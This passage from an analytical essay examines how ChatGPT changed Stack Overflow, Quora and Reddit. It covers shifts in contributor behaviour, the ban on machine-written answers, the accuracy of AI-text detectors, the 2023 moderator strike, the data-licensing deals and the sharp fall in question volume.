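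Y = β₀ + β₁ × (weeks since the start) + β₂ × (0 before the release, 1 after) + β₃ × (weeks since the release)

β₂ is the sudden jump at the release and β₃ is any change in the slope afterwards. The table gives the level at the start of the period and the jump for three outcomes.

| | Habitual askers | Habitual answerers | Low-activity users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 11,324 | 20,650 | 883,382 |
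| Answers per person per week | 1.10 | 3.76 | 1.18 |
| Jump at release | +0.18 | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | 0.562 | 0.618 | 0.573 |
| Jump at release | +0.018 | −0.001 | +0.017 |
| Share of answers accepted | 34.3% | 40.1% | 17.4% |
| Jump at release | −2.0 points | +2.3 points | +5.3 points |

Habitual askers each wrote more answers, their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and other users accepted a smaller share of them. That share kept falling, by roughly another 0.1 points a week relative to the earlier trend. Habitual answerers wrote fewer answers and had more of them accepted. Their output also kept falling, and a year after ChatGPT's release it was about 0.9 answers a week, or around a quarter, below the earlier trend.

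Kim and colleagues checked several other reasons why askers might have had fewer answers accepted. Askers had not turned to harder questions any more than answerers had, nor to questions whose authors never accept an answer. They also faced fewer competing answers than before. Kim and colleagues therefore favour the remaining explanations, which are mistakes in the answers or a growing preference for established authors.

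This fits the story of cheap polished answers quite well. Several details in the same data fit it less well.

Habitual askers as a group did not write more answers. The weekly averages evidently count only people who answered that week, since low-activity users could not otherwise average more than one. Among the askers, 7,308 wrote at least one answer in the year before the release and 3,413 did so in the year after. Those who answered in both years wrote about the same number, 2.77 each before and 2.75 after. The group's average rose because 4,506 people who had written few answers stopped, while 611 who had written none began and wrote slightly more than those who stopped had. If these per-person averages are yearly totals, the group's output fell from about 16,000 answers to about 9,100. Only the 611 look like people a language model might have turned into answerers.

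Some of the shift between roles would have happened without ChatGPT. A user might post ten times a year, with three in ten posts being answers in the long run. By luck alone, this user has a 38% chance of writing two answers or fewer in a given year and so counting as a habitual asker. The expected number of answers the next year is still three, so the user would seem to have shifted toward answering. The same thing happens to answerers in the other direction. Because Kim and colleagues assigned the roles from the year before the release, this drift begins exactly at the release. They got similar results with other cut-offs, but those produce the same drift. Running the analysis on an earlier pair of years would show how large it is.

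The similarity measure also needs careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 of the questions and used a second model to score how close in meaning each human answer was to the machine's, with higher scores for closer matches. Habitual answerers scored 0.618 before ChatGPT existed, while habitual askers scored only about 0.58 even after their jump. The closest matches therefore came from experienced contributors who could not have been using ChatGPT, perhaps because competent answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. One of the closest matches that Kim and colleagues print explains that the "NC" in a Windows message name stands for "non-client", a fact that can be written in only a few ways.

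A rise from 0.562 to 0.580 could therefore mean that askers were copying from ChatGPT, or that the weaker answerers among them had left. If copying was the cause, and a copied answer would score between 0.8 and 0.9, only one answer in thirteen to one in nineteen had to be copied to produce the whole rise. However, the public data omit deleted posts, including answers that moderators removed under the ban. People who joined after the release are also missing, and they may include the heaviest users of ChatGPT.

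The results for low-activity users are the hardest to explain. These users make up 95% of the sample, and their answers moved towards ChatGPT's nearly as much as the askers' did, yet the accepted share of their answers rose by 5.3 points. If the askers' answers were accepted less often because they were machine-like, the same should have happened to the low-activity users' answers.

Kim and colleagues do not claim that AI use caused the changes. A further reason for their caution is that the ban came five days after the release, so the two events can hardly be separated in weekly data.

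### What the ban changed

A comparison with another site can help separate them. In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues (2026) studied Stack Overflow and used AskProgramming, a Reddit forum where people ask similar questions, as a comparison without the ban. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on Reddit from the change on Stack Overflow. For example, if answers grew by 15 words on Stack Overflow and by 5 on Reddit, the method would attribute 10 of those 15 words to the ban.

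After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than the comparison predicted, and they received more upvotes. Questions did not change in style. People posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggests there were fewer first-time contributors. The ban seems to have reduced the number of posts but led to answers that voters liked better.

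Subtracting the change on Reddit removes the effect of ChatGPT only if the chatbot affected both sites equally. It may well have drawn more people away from Stack Overflow, where people mostly ask short factual questions, and the fall in posts would then have little to do with the ban. The answers became longer and more positive, but Kabir and colleagues described ChatGPT's writing the same way, so some of the change could be due to undetected machine text.

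Borwankar and colleagues have two further pieces of evidence that make this less likely. They report that a separate event, Italy's temporary nationwide block on ChatGPT, supports their findings. They also asked 440 people to imagine a site that restricts AI-generated content, and found that contributors respond by displaying their knowledge more. That would explain the longer, more elaborate answers, but it doesn't make them more correct.

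### Detecting machine text

Enforcing a ban on machine-generated answers requires recognising them. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, but they saw it beside a human answer to the same question and knew that one of the two was ChatGPT's. Moderators usually have to judge a suspicious post on its own.

SOGPTSpotter, the detector that Ma and colleagues built, recreates some of that comparison. It uses a language model to write a reference answer to the question in a deliberately machine-like style. A neural network then turns the reference and the suspect answer into lists of numbers and measures the distance between them. If they are close enough, the detector flags the suspect answer as machine-generated.

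Ma and colleagues trained the network on sets of three texts: a reference, another machine answer and a human answer. For each set, training reduces

max(0, D(reference, machine) − D(reference, human) + 0.6)

where D is the distance between two texts. The expression reaches zero once the human answer is at least 0.6 further from the reference than the machine answer is.

They tested their detector on 600 human answers and 600 machine-generated ones. The error rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for it and three other detectors.

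| Detector | Machine answers missed | Human answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 25.0% | 14.5% |
| DetectGPT | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| RoBERTa, retrained on the same answers | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| SOGPTSpotter | 3.3% | 1.3% |

A moderator who relied on GPTZero or DetectGPT, which are both general-purpose tools, would have accused at least one in seven innocent authors. SOGPTSpotter wrongly flagged 8 of the 600 human-written answers.

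Even a false-positive rate of 1.3% can make most flags wrong when machine-generated answers are rare. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to polish. If one answer in ten is machine-generated, 89% of the answers that SOGPTSpotter flags are correctly flagged. If one in a hundred is, the share falls to 42%.

The human answers in the test were also unusually good, because Ma and colleagues took accepted answers with more than five upvotes from users with more than 1,000 reputation points. Moderators are most likely to suspect newcomers, and the test did not measure how often the detector would wrongly flag their answers. The detector is weaker on short answers and on answers that are mostly code. Swapping words for synonyms lowered its F1-score, which combines precision and recall, from 97.6 to 94.4. It scored 91.2 on answers by Claude 3, a rival model from 2024. Ma and colleagues did not test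 it on current models.

Ma and colleagues tested SOGPTSpotter on the live site, where it flagged 146 of 50,000 answers posted between the end of November 2022 and April 2024. They chose 50 of the flagged answers and submitted edits that replaced the text with a note that the content was AI-generated. Reviewers approved 47 of the edits, which removed those answers from the site. This is encouraging, but the reviewers were judging an accusation and had no more proof than anyone else that the answers were AI-generated.

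The detector flagged only 146 answers on the live site. If it had wrongly flagged 1.3% of human answers there, as it did in the test, it would have flagged more than 600 by mistake, in addition to any machine-generated answers. It must have been much less likely to flag answers on the live site than in the test. Fewer human authors were wrongly flagged as a result, but the detector probably also missed more than 3.3% of the machine-generated answers, and nobody checked the 49,854 answers it passed. The field trial therefore can't show how much machine-generated text the site contains.

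Ma and colleagues also left out answers that a person and a model write together. Someone who takes a draft from a language model, runs the code, fixes the bug and posts the result has done the checking that the moderators found missing in 2022. The policy forbids that post too, and no detector in the table has been shown to distinguish it from an answer copied without checking.

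## When the company wants more content than its volunteers will vouch for

On most community question-and-answer sites, volunteers enforce rules such as bans on machine-generated answers. The company that owns the site does little of the checking, but it earns money when people visit, so it may want to keep posts or users that the volunteers would remove. Quora and Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, have both had this problem. Quora paid users to bring in traffic. Stack Exchange paid nobody to post, but in May 2023 it told its moderators to stop acting on most suspected machine-generated answers, and many of them went on strike.

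### Quora pays for questions

Quora began showing advertisements in 2016, and some of its most valued contributors suggested that it share the revenue. One of them, a "Top Writer" named Williams, joined the Partner Program that Quora then created. Williams told Slate that the program paid people for asking questions but not for answering them, in an article that *Why Quora Isn’t Useful Anymore* quotes.

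*Earn from Quora Partner Program* (2019), an anonymous blog post from April, says the program was then almost a year old, so it probably began in the spring of 2018. The post also reproduces Quora's invitation, which offered partners money for asking questions that many people wanted answered and for requesting answers from qualified writers. HackerNoon's *What’s the business of Quora* (2018) quotes an announcement in which Quora promised to pay for "good questions that many people in the world may have".

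By participants' accounts, the Quora Partner Program paid more for popular questions, which were not necessarily good ones. *How To Make Money With Quora Partner Program* (2021), a participant's guide, recommends questions that keep attracting readers from Google. It warns that a question stops earning after a year, even if it was still making hundreds of dollars a month.

The one-year limit gave partners a reason to keep posting. Suppose each question earns $1 a month. Someone who wants $100 a month needs 100 questions less than a year old, so they must post eight or nine new ones every month. Without the limit, they could stop after the first hundred. Partners also depended on other people's unpaid work, since a question page is more useful to visitors once it has an answer. The scheme encouraged partners to request answers regardless of how long those answers took to write.

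Williams complained that the program was about drawing views and adding pages for search engines to list, and did nothing to encourage good answers. A vaguer complaint appears in a comment on Slashdot's *Is AI Hastening the Demise of Quora*, where a former landlord who used to write careful answers on Quora says the site had long promoted popular or inflammatory answers over accurate ones. These anecdotes come from disappointed contributors and don't separate the effect of the payments from that of Quora's other decisions, such as which answers to show first. The Partner Program is still the closest thing to a volume target on the sites discussed so far, because partners could raise their income just by asking more questions.

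Quora later added ways to earn from answers. OpenGenus' *How to earn from Quora* calls payment for questions the "original earning method" and describes a newer one based on Quora+, a paid subscription. It estimates that content with 100,000 views might earn $2 from subscribers' reading, while persuading one reader to subscribe might earn about $5. If those guesses are right, one new subscriber earns the writer as much as 250,000 views. Writers can encourage people to subscribe by putting an answer behind a paywall, which hides everything after the opening sentence, so readers have to decide whether to pay before they can judge the answer.

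### Machine answers on Quora's own pages

By 2024 Quora was also publishing machine-generated answers itself. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) quotes a TechCrunch report from that May, which found that some question pages showed an answer from Poe, Quora's chatbot service, with a link to ask it more questions. According to the Slashdot summary, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given Quora $75 million solely to develop Poe.

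A clearly labelled machine-generated answer harms the quality signals less than one a user pastes in as their own, because readers know not to take its polish as a sign of expertise. But unlike an ordinary contributor, Quora has a conflict of interest, because it decides where each answer appears and gains when a reader follows the link to Poe. A commenter in *Why Quora Isn't Useful Anymore* also complains that Google was repeating Quora's machine-generated answers in its search results, where the label may not appear.

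For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 217 people about such changes and interviewed 11. Respondents increasingly used AI for convenience but trusted its accuracy less than that of online communities, which they still preferred for complex or ambiguous questions. Pang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the most active members favour strict rules and labels for AI content, while less active ones would let good and bad answers compete. They recruited partly through Reddit and Zhihu, so the sample doesn't represent the public. Still, it would make sense for people who check answers to want stricter rules than people who only read them.

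### The instruction of May 2023

Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers was very popular with the people who vote on the network's policies. Its net score of 5,249 was the highest ever on the network's discussion site, according to *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026). Moderators could suspend users for 30 days for a first offence.

On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to accept only a voluntary admission by the poster as evidence that an answer came from ChatGPT. Stack Exchange (2023) published the full text of the instructions two months later. Moderators could not ask for an admission, but pasted text that mentioned ChatGPT's own knowledge cutoff counted as one. They had to reject reports that relied on detection software or intuition. They could still suspend people who repeatedly posted poor content, as long as they gave poor quality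 as the reason.

The company had tested detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed and found that the detectors wrongly flagged 32% of them. If 2.5% of answers were machine-generated, as the company estimated for early 2023, only about 7% of such a detector's flags would be correct, even if it caught every machine-generated answer.

The company also compared each country's share of suspensions for using ChatGPT with its share of activity on the network. Relative to their activity, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times the expected number of suspensions, users in India 1.75 times, and users in the United States 0.6 times. The company blamed detectors that mistake non-native speakers' English for machine-generated text, and cited outside research that found this bias. But one reader replied that some countries might simply have more ChatGPT enthusiasts, and people writing in a second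 language do have more to gain from a chatbot. A fair test would compare suspensions with the number of machine-generated answers from each country, but nobody knew that number.

Moderators objected that the company had tested the wrong thing. Zoe, one of the strikers, told DevClass that most of their methods did not use detectors, because detectors were unreliable. The 32% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often moderators were wrong. Zoe also complained that the version of the policy published on 30 May glossed over the order to stop suspending people. Moderators had both versions but were not allowed to reveal the private one.

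The remaining option, acting on poor quality, required much more work. Cody Gray, a Stack Overflow moderator whose comment appears in *Timeline for Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* (2023), explained that moderators would have to judge each answer's technical merits, which they had not done before. They also could no longer tell people the real reason for a suspension, so suspended users would not learn what to stop doing.

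### Was the company after volume?

That June, Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice-president of community, published its case in *GPT on the platform*. The argument is about "frequent answerers", people who post at least three answers in a week. They had been writing about half the site's answers.

| | Earlier level | Level in the June 2023 post |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent answerers (ChatGPT's release = 100) | 100 | 58 |
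| Share of them suspended within three weeks | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Estimated machine-generated answers a week | about 700 | 70–100 |

The last row is based on drafts, which the site saves a few seconds after somebody stops typing. A pasted answer usually leaves fewer drafts than one written on the page. Some people write their own answers elsewhere and paste them in, so the method can give a rough total but can't identify individual offenders.

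Beaudette reasoned that if the suspended people had each posted three machine-generated answers in a week, there would have been at least 330 such answers. The estimate from the drafts was fewer than 100, so many of the suspensions were probably mistakes.

But the true number could be lower than 330, which assumes that 110 people each pasted three answers and wrote none themselves. If each had pasted one and written two, the total would be 110, close to the estimate from drafts. That is possible because moderators could suspend people for a first offence, though someone who pasted one answer may well have pasted more. People who knew about the ban might also have started editing what they pasted, which would leave more drafts and make the draft-based estimate too low.

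Beaudette also tried to connect the suspensions to the loss of frequent answerers. In a typical week, 32% of them had also been frequent answerers at some point in the previous eight weeks. If moderators suspended regulars and newcomers at the same 7% rate, the group would lose about 2.2% a week (7% of 32%). The actual loss was 2.4%. However, IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports that the company told the press the suspensions had mostly affected people with little or no history on the site. If regulars were suspended at a quarter of the average rate, the same calculation would give a loss of only 0.6% a week, and suspensions would explain little of the decline.

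The company also cited as evidence that its staff could not substantiate many of the suspensions people appealed. It later emerged in the strike negotiations that staff had internal guidance almost never to contact moderators about their decisions. Moderators may therefore have had some of the missing evidence without being asked for it.

The moderators may still have made many mistakes. Beaudette wrote that it was impossible to list the wrongful suspensions because nobody could reliably tell who or what had written an answer. For the same reason, moderators could not prove their accuracy.

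The company seems to have wanted to keep people more than to add content. Beaudette feared for the network's survival and focused on the people who produced half of its answers, which suggests that the company wanted volume, but the instruction could not have added much. If 700 machine-generated answers made up 2.5% of the weekly total, the total was about 28,000, and keeping another 100 would have raised it by less than half a percent. Even a return to 700 a week would not have made up for losing 42% of frequent answerers. The company had also made new users wait 30 minutes between their first posts instead of 3, which discourages rapid posting.

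The two sides also disagreed about which mistakes were worse. Suppose a moderator believes that an answer has probability p of being machine-generated. Acting against it does harm R if a person wrote it, and leaving it does harm K if a machine did. The moderator should act when

p > R / (R + K)

If a wrongful suspension and a missed machine-generated answer are equally harmful, the threshold for suspending someone is 50%. Beaudette wanted no more than one wrongful suspension in 50. If every suspension had to meet that standard, the threshold would be 98%, which makes sense only if a wrongful suspension is 49 times as bad as a missed machine-generated answer. The May instruction went further by ruling out suspensions based on circumstantial evidence alone, however strong. A company that was losing contributors might well treat wrongful suspensions as very harmful, while moderators who had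 spent years building a reliable archive would give more weight to the harm from missed answers.

### The strike and its settlement

On 5 June 2023 moderators and other users published an open letter announcing that they would stop moderating. They wanted the company to withdraw the policy or change it so that they could enforce the ban again. They also asked it to publish the private instruction, consult them before major changes, and be honest about its relationship with the community.

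More than 1,100 people had signed by 9 June, including over 100 of the network's 538 official moderators. The company told Gizmodo that 11% of moderators had stopped some of their work, and later told IT Brew 22%. It called this a small number, but many of the most active teams were on strike. Flags and spam piled up, especially on Stack Overflow. On the mathematics site, moderators did almost nothing for about four weeks, and more than 500 reports from users went unanswered.

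Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, trace the strike to older grievances. They analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy discussions and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many referred to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica Cellio, without warning or a clear explanation, and several other moderators resigned. Jon Ericson, who was no longer active on the network, puts the same incident first in his list of key events in *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023). One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that the AI problem would probably not have caused a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company.

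Some of these grievances were about whether to choose more participation or tighter quality control. Interviewees criticised a company proposal to let people vote without first earning reputation, because they saw the threshold as a way to keep inexperienced users from deciding which answers appeared first. They also objected when the company stopped publishing its "data dump", a free copy of everything users had written, while planning to charge for access to its data.

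The interviews probably overrepresent the strikers' side. Wu and colleagues contacted 195 people, partly through a chat server created for the strike, and interviewed the 14 a year or more after it ended. People who have fallen out with a company may also remember its earlier conduct as worse than it seemed at the time. But the strikers made the same complaint in 2023, when they wrote that they were protesting policies imposed without consultation, not AI in general.

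The two sides announced an agreement on 2 August. Moderators could again remove an answer if it showed one strong sign of machine authorship or several weaker ones. The list of signs stayed private, like the company's tests for voting fraud. The company would give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy, and could no longer order them to act against users under a secret policy. It also agreed to keep publishing the data dump. Finally, it agreed to warn people about the ban when they pasted text into the answer box, because many of the users moderators had suspended or warned had not known about it.

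Stack Exchange formally withdrew the May policy, and Beaudette apologised to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism. Moderators polled on the strikers' chat server voted 50 to 0 in favour of ending the strike, and the organisers ended it on 7 August.

The agreement also let moderators rule that the company had broken its commitments to them. Under the provisional numbers, at least 108 of the network's 541 moderators would have to vote, and 90% of the voters would have to agree. About 125 moderators had signed the strike letter, so they could have met both conditions on their own. However, the company would only have to reverse its action and apologise.

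*Reshaping platform governmentality*, another study of the strike, found that moderators had used the site's own features to resist the company. But they could not easily take the community elsewhere. Some contributors moved to Codidact, a non-profit site with a similar design, but one person who stayed told fellow users that nowhere else had so many people writing carefully curated answers. Distrust outlasted the agreement. In *How to fix Stack Overflow* (2024), one of the site's 27 elected moderators complained that the company had announced a long series of badly planned changes since overruling the community on AI, while users were still asking for the same improvements.

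### Selling the archive

In May 2024 the company announced a partnership with OpenAI, which would pay for continuous access to Stack Overflow's public content and use it to train and improve its models. The company said ChatGPT would credit the content it used. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models in its own products.

Scholtz and colleagues followed the reaction to this and three related announcements on the network's discussion site. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

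| Announcement | Views | Net score | Net downvotes per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 | 19 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 | 18 |
| ChatGPT integration | 23,820 | −216 | 9 |
| 2025 developer survey | 13,306 | −131 | 10 |

The OpenAI announcement had by far the worst score, but it also had the most readers. Relative to readership, users disliked the two partnership announcements about equally, and roughly twice as much as the other two.

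One widely supported comment about the Google deal read, "We are literally curating Google’s data set for free". Other commenters objected that nobody had asked for their consent, or that they would receive neither money nor proper credit. Contributors had published their work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, as long as they give credit and release any adaptations under the same licence. Many doubted that a language model could meet those conditions.

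Some people deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. Scholtz and colleagues show one user removing 1,192 characters from a post and another replacing text with a long string of the letter h. Others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* (Werdmuller, 2024) quotes a report that the company banned people who deleted their answers.

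Restorations of earlier versions rose sharply around the time of the announcement. Because volunteers could bring back the originals, the protest probably took little from OpenAI, but it did take up those volunteers' time. Scholtz and colleagues did not count the defaced answers, and they caution that their study can't establish what caused the restorations.

The reactions may not represent most users. Scholtz and colleagues analysed 81 of 328 posts about the announcements in detail, all by people with more than 1,000 reputation points, who make up about 9% of active users. Only 38% of active users have enough points to cast a downvote. But the users with the most points also do much of the editing and reviewing, so the company needs their goodwill more than an average visitor's.

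The partnerships also gave the company a new reason to care about quality. Buyers who want material for training language models can already get machine-generated answers cheaply, so Stack Overflow's content is presumably worth more to them if people wrote and checked it. The company may earn less from visitors as its archive becomes more valuable to AI developers, but it still relies on unpaid volunteers to keep the archive accurate.

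### Moderation as unpaid checking

More posts require more checking. The researchers who labelled ChatGPT's errors spent 25 minutes on each answer, and the company estimated that there were 700 machine-generated answers a week in early 2023. At that pace, moderators would have needed about 290 hours a week to check them all. Divided among 27 moderators, that is nearly 11 hours each, on top of their other work. But other users share the checking, and an experienced moderator can often recognise a pasted answer in much less time.

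Moderators did act on many answers. Beaudette calculated that if even one suspension in 50 had been wrong, moderators would have wrongly suspended about 150 people on Stack Overflow in six months. That implies roughly 7,500 suspensions, or about eleven a week for each of 27 moderators.

Delays can grow much faster than the number of posts. Suppose a team can give 40 hours a week and needs 10 minutes for each suspicious answer, so that it can handle μ = 240 a week. If λ answers arrive each week at random times, the simplest queueing model gives the average time from arrival to decision as

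1 / (μ − λ) weeks

At 200 answers a week, a decision takes about 4 hours. At 230, it takes about 17 hours, so 15% more answers quadruple the delay. At 300, the team falls behind by another 60 answers every week. If the team had to check the technical merits of each answer at 25 minutes apiece, it could handle only 96 a week, too few to keep up with even the original 200. This is why moderators cared so much whether they could act on signs of machine authorship or had to judge quality instead.

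Reddit's moderators do similar work on discussion forums they largely run themselves. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that the moderators' labour was worth at least $3.4 million in 2020, at the going rate for comparable services. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of how Reddit's moderators handle machine-generated content, concluded that the disruption to online communities had "already begun".

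AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history, has unusually strict moderators. Gilbert (2026), a researcher and one of those moderators, describes the work in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Early answers have an advantage in Reddit's voting, as they do on Stack Overflow. The moderators counteract this by removing everything that isn't a detailed, well-informed answer, including jokes, links and short replies. This gives experts time to write, but volunteers have to judge every answer and can't leave the weak ones for voters to sort out.

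Since late 2022 the moderators have also had to judge whether a person wrote each answer. Gilbert says this leaves them less time to judge expertise, which readers rely on them to do. It has also made members suspicious of one another. They have accused real experts of using AI, including a famous historian who had contributed for years, and the accused are often people with disabilities or people still learning English. The moderators delete public accusations, but they have sometimes mistaken people for AI themselves and banned them. The forum allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal. Even so, Gilbert has seen people withdraw after a false accusation, as Stack Exchange's managers feared.

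## How far participation has fallen, and why

Stack Exchange's managers worried in 2023 about losing the people who wrote half of Stack Overflow's answers. The site has also lost nearly all its new questions, which fell from about 207,000 in March 2014, its busiest month, to about 1,300 in July 2026. How much of this decline to blame on bad incentives depends partly on when it happened, because some possible causes are much older than others.

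### A slow fall and a fast one

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database.

| Year | New questions | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −14% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −28% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
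| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

Users asked another 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026, about as many as in two days of 2016.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline to around 2014, and no month since March 2014 has had as many questions. But the yearly totals stayed above two million until 2017. In *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a former contributor counted the questions in all 216 months from August 2008 and found a sustained fall only from March 2018, when the count was 14.2% lower than a year earlier. So Stack Overflow stopped growing around 2014 and began to shrink around 2018, with a brief recovery in the pandemic year of 2020.

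The number of questions asked each year fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, then by 92% between 2022 and 2025, after ChatGPT's release. The earlier fall accounts for more of the decline than these percentages suggest. The site received about 850,000 fewer questions in 2022 than in 2016, and the yearly number dropped by another 1.23 million by 2025, so 41% of the decline came before the chatbot could have had much effect.

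If the earlier decline had simply continued, the site would have had far more questions in 2025 than the actual 109,000. Questions fell by an average of 7.9% a year from 2016 to 2022, and three more years at that rate would have brought the 2025 total to about 1.05 million. From 2020 to 2022 they fell by about 15% a year, and continuing at that rate would have given about 820,000, still more than seven times the actual total. Both projections assume that the decline would not have sped up on its own, but it might have, since people have less reason to ask when fewer are left to answer.

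### Why the counts differ

In early August, PPC Land counted 1,442 questions for July 2026. The former contributor counted 1,346, and Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reported 1,304 in mid-August. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives 1,175, using data up to 24 October.

The standard count leaves out deleted questions, and people keep deleting them long after the month ends. Nearly a fifth of the questions from July 2026 were deleted in under three months. A post on GitHub Gist gave a count of 25,566 questions for December 2024, but only 17,938 remained by August 2026.

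Older months have had more time to lose questions, so PPC Land thinks the true fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the 99.3% in the data. But the correction hardly matters for a fall this large. If users had originally asked 300,000 questions in March 2014, the fall would be 99.5%.

Counts for incomplete months can mislead much more. PPC Land's data show 40 questions for August 2026 because the month had just begun. KIberblick counted 1,019 for the whole month.

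The latest full month in KIberblick's table is September 2026, with 969 questions. October had 808 by the 24th, a pace of about 1,040 for the month. These figures should be treated with caution because sources disagree about earlier months. KIberblick gives 4,166 questions for December 2025 and 1,705 for June 2026, but PPC Land had earlier found 3,314 and 1,076, and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 for that December. Deletions can only lower a count, so at least some of these numbers are wrong. Still, all the recent counts are between about 1,000 and 2,000 a month, which is how many questions the site got in about half a day in late 2022.

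### Answers

Answers are harder to track because most reports count only questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) counted questions and answers together, and the total fell from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Subtracting PPC Land's question counts leaves roughly 68,000 answers a week in 2016 and 34,000 in 2022. These estimates are approximate because the two sources counted at different times, but they suggest that answers halved while questions fell by 39%.

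jpluimers (2026), in *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI*, used a version of the data that includes deleted posts. On that chart answers outnumber questions until about 2018 and fall behind them from 2020. The ratio is lower than in the subtraction above, perhaps because people delete unanswered questions more often, but it moves in the same direction. Answering was therefore already falling faster than asking before anyone could put a question to ChatGPT.

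Questions and answers combined fell to about 40,000 a week within six months of ChatGPT's release and to 30,000 by May 2024. A reader who replied to Stack Overflow's account of its traffic wrote that questions and answers had each fallen by more than 70% since May 2020, and upvotes and acceptances by between 60% and 80%. If those figures are right, voting fell about as fast as posting.

### The company's reply

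On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community responded to reports of the site's death in a post that Slashdot quotes at length. In the quoted passage, the vice-president doesn't dispute the counts, but points out that while 64% of respondents to the company's 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to check AI-generated answers. The company has other products, including its software for workplaces and a trial service where AI agents share and verify solutions. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had already said in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) that "Stack is far from dead".

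This is a fair defence of the business, but it gives little indication of whether the volunteers' site can recover. The survey drew 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, 2026). People who have forgotten about the site are presumably less likely to respond, so the 64% may understate how many developers have stopped asking their simple questions there. The total number of hard questions can also fall even if the people who stay ask harder questions than before.

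### Estimates of ChatGPT's effect

A before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from whatever was already driving people away, so researchers have looked for something to compare the site with. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, collected earlier estimates and added their own. The table includes the main earlier ones, by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), Xue and colleagues (2026), and Gao and Hahn (2025).

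| Study | Where | Compared with | Change in posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Four other sites | −25% after six months |
| Burtch and colleagues | Stack Overflow | An estimate of normal activity for the season | About −20% within 15 weeks |
| Xue and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Other activity on Stack Overflow | −14% on average |
| Burtch and colleagues | Reddit's developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No fall |
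| Gao and Hahn | 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 Reddit informational communities | 90 Reddit hobby communities | +5.1% |

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose comparison sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were Stack Exchange's mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site, Segmentfault, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The researchers used difference-in-differences, as Borwankar and colleagues did for the ban, with this model:

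log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the release, otherwise 0)

The site effect accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect accounts for changes shared by all five sites. The remaining change on Stack Overflow, β, is −0.163, which is a fall of 15% (e^−0.163 ≈ 0.85) averaged over the six months. Estimated week by week, the fall grew as more people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

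Stack Overflow fell from 60,000 posts a week to 40,000, a drop of a third. A 25% fall relative to the other sites means that it would have had about 53,000 posts a week if it had followed their trend. By this comparison, about 7,000 of the 20,000 lost posts were due to things that affected all the sites, and the other 13,000 to something particular to Stack Overflow.

Based on the published standard error, the average fall in posts could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the estimate is a fall of 10%, with a range from a 20% fall to a 1% rise.

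del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard their 25% as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too, and subtracting their losses makes Stack Overflow's look smaller. But Ibrahim and Zaki object that the estimate also contains anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. One such thing is the ban on machine-generated answers. Going by the company's estimate of about 700 a week, removing them could hardly account for a gap of 13,000 posts, though suspensions may have cost the site some of their authors' other posts. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns that the moderators' strike also disturbed the numbers, but the strike began in June 2023, just after this study's data end.

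Burtch and colleagues reached a similar figure using a different method. Xue and colleagues did too, although an earlier version of their study put the fall at only 2.6%. Together, these results make a fall of between a seventh and a quarter in the first months fairly credible.

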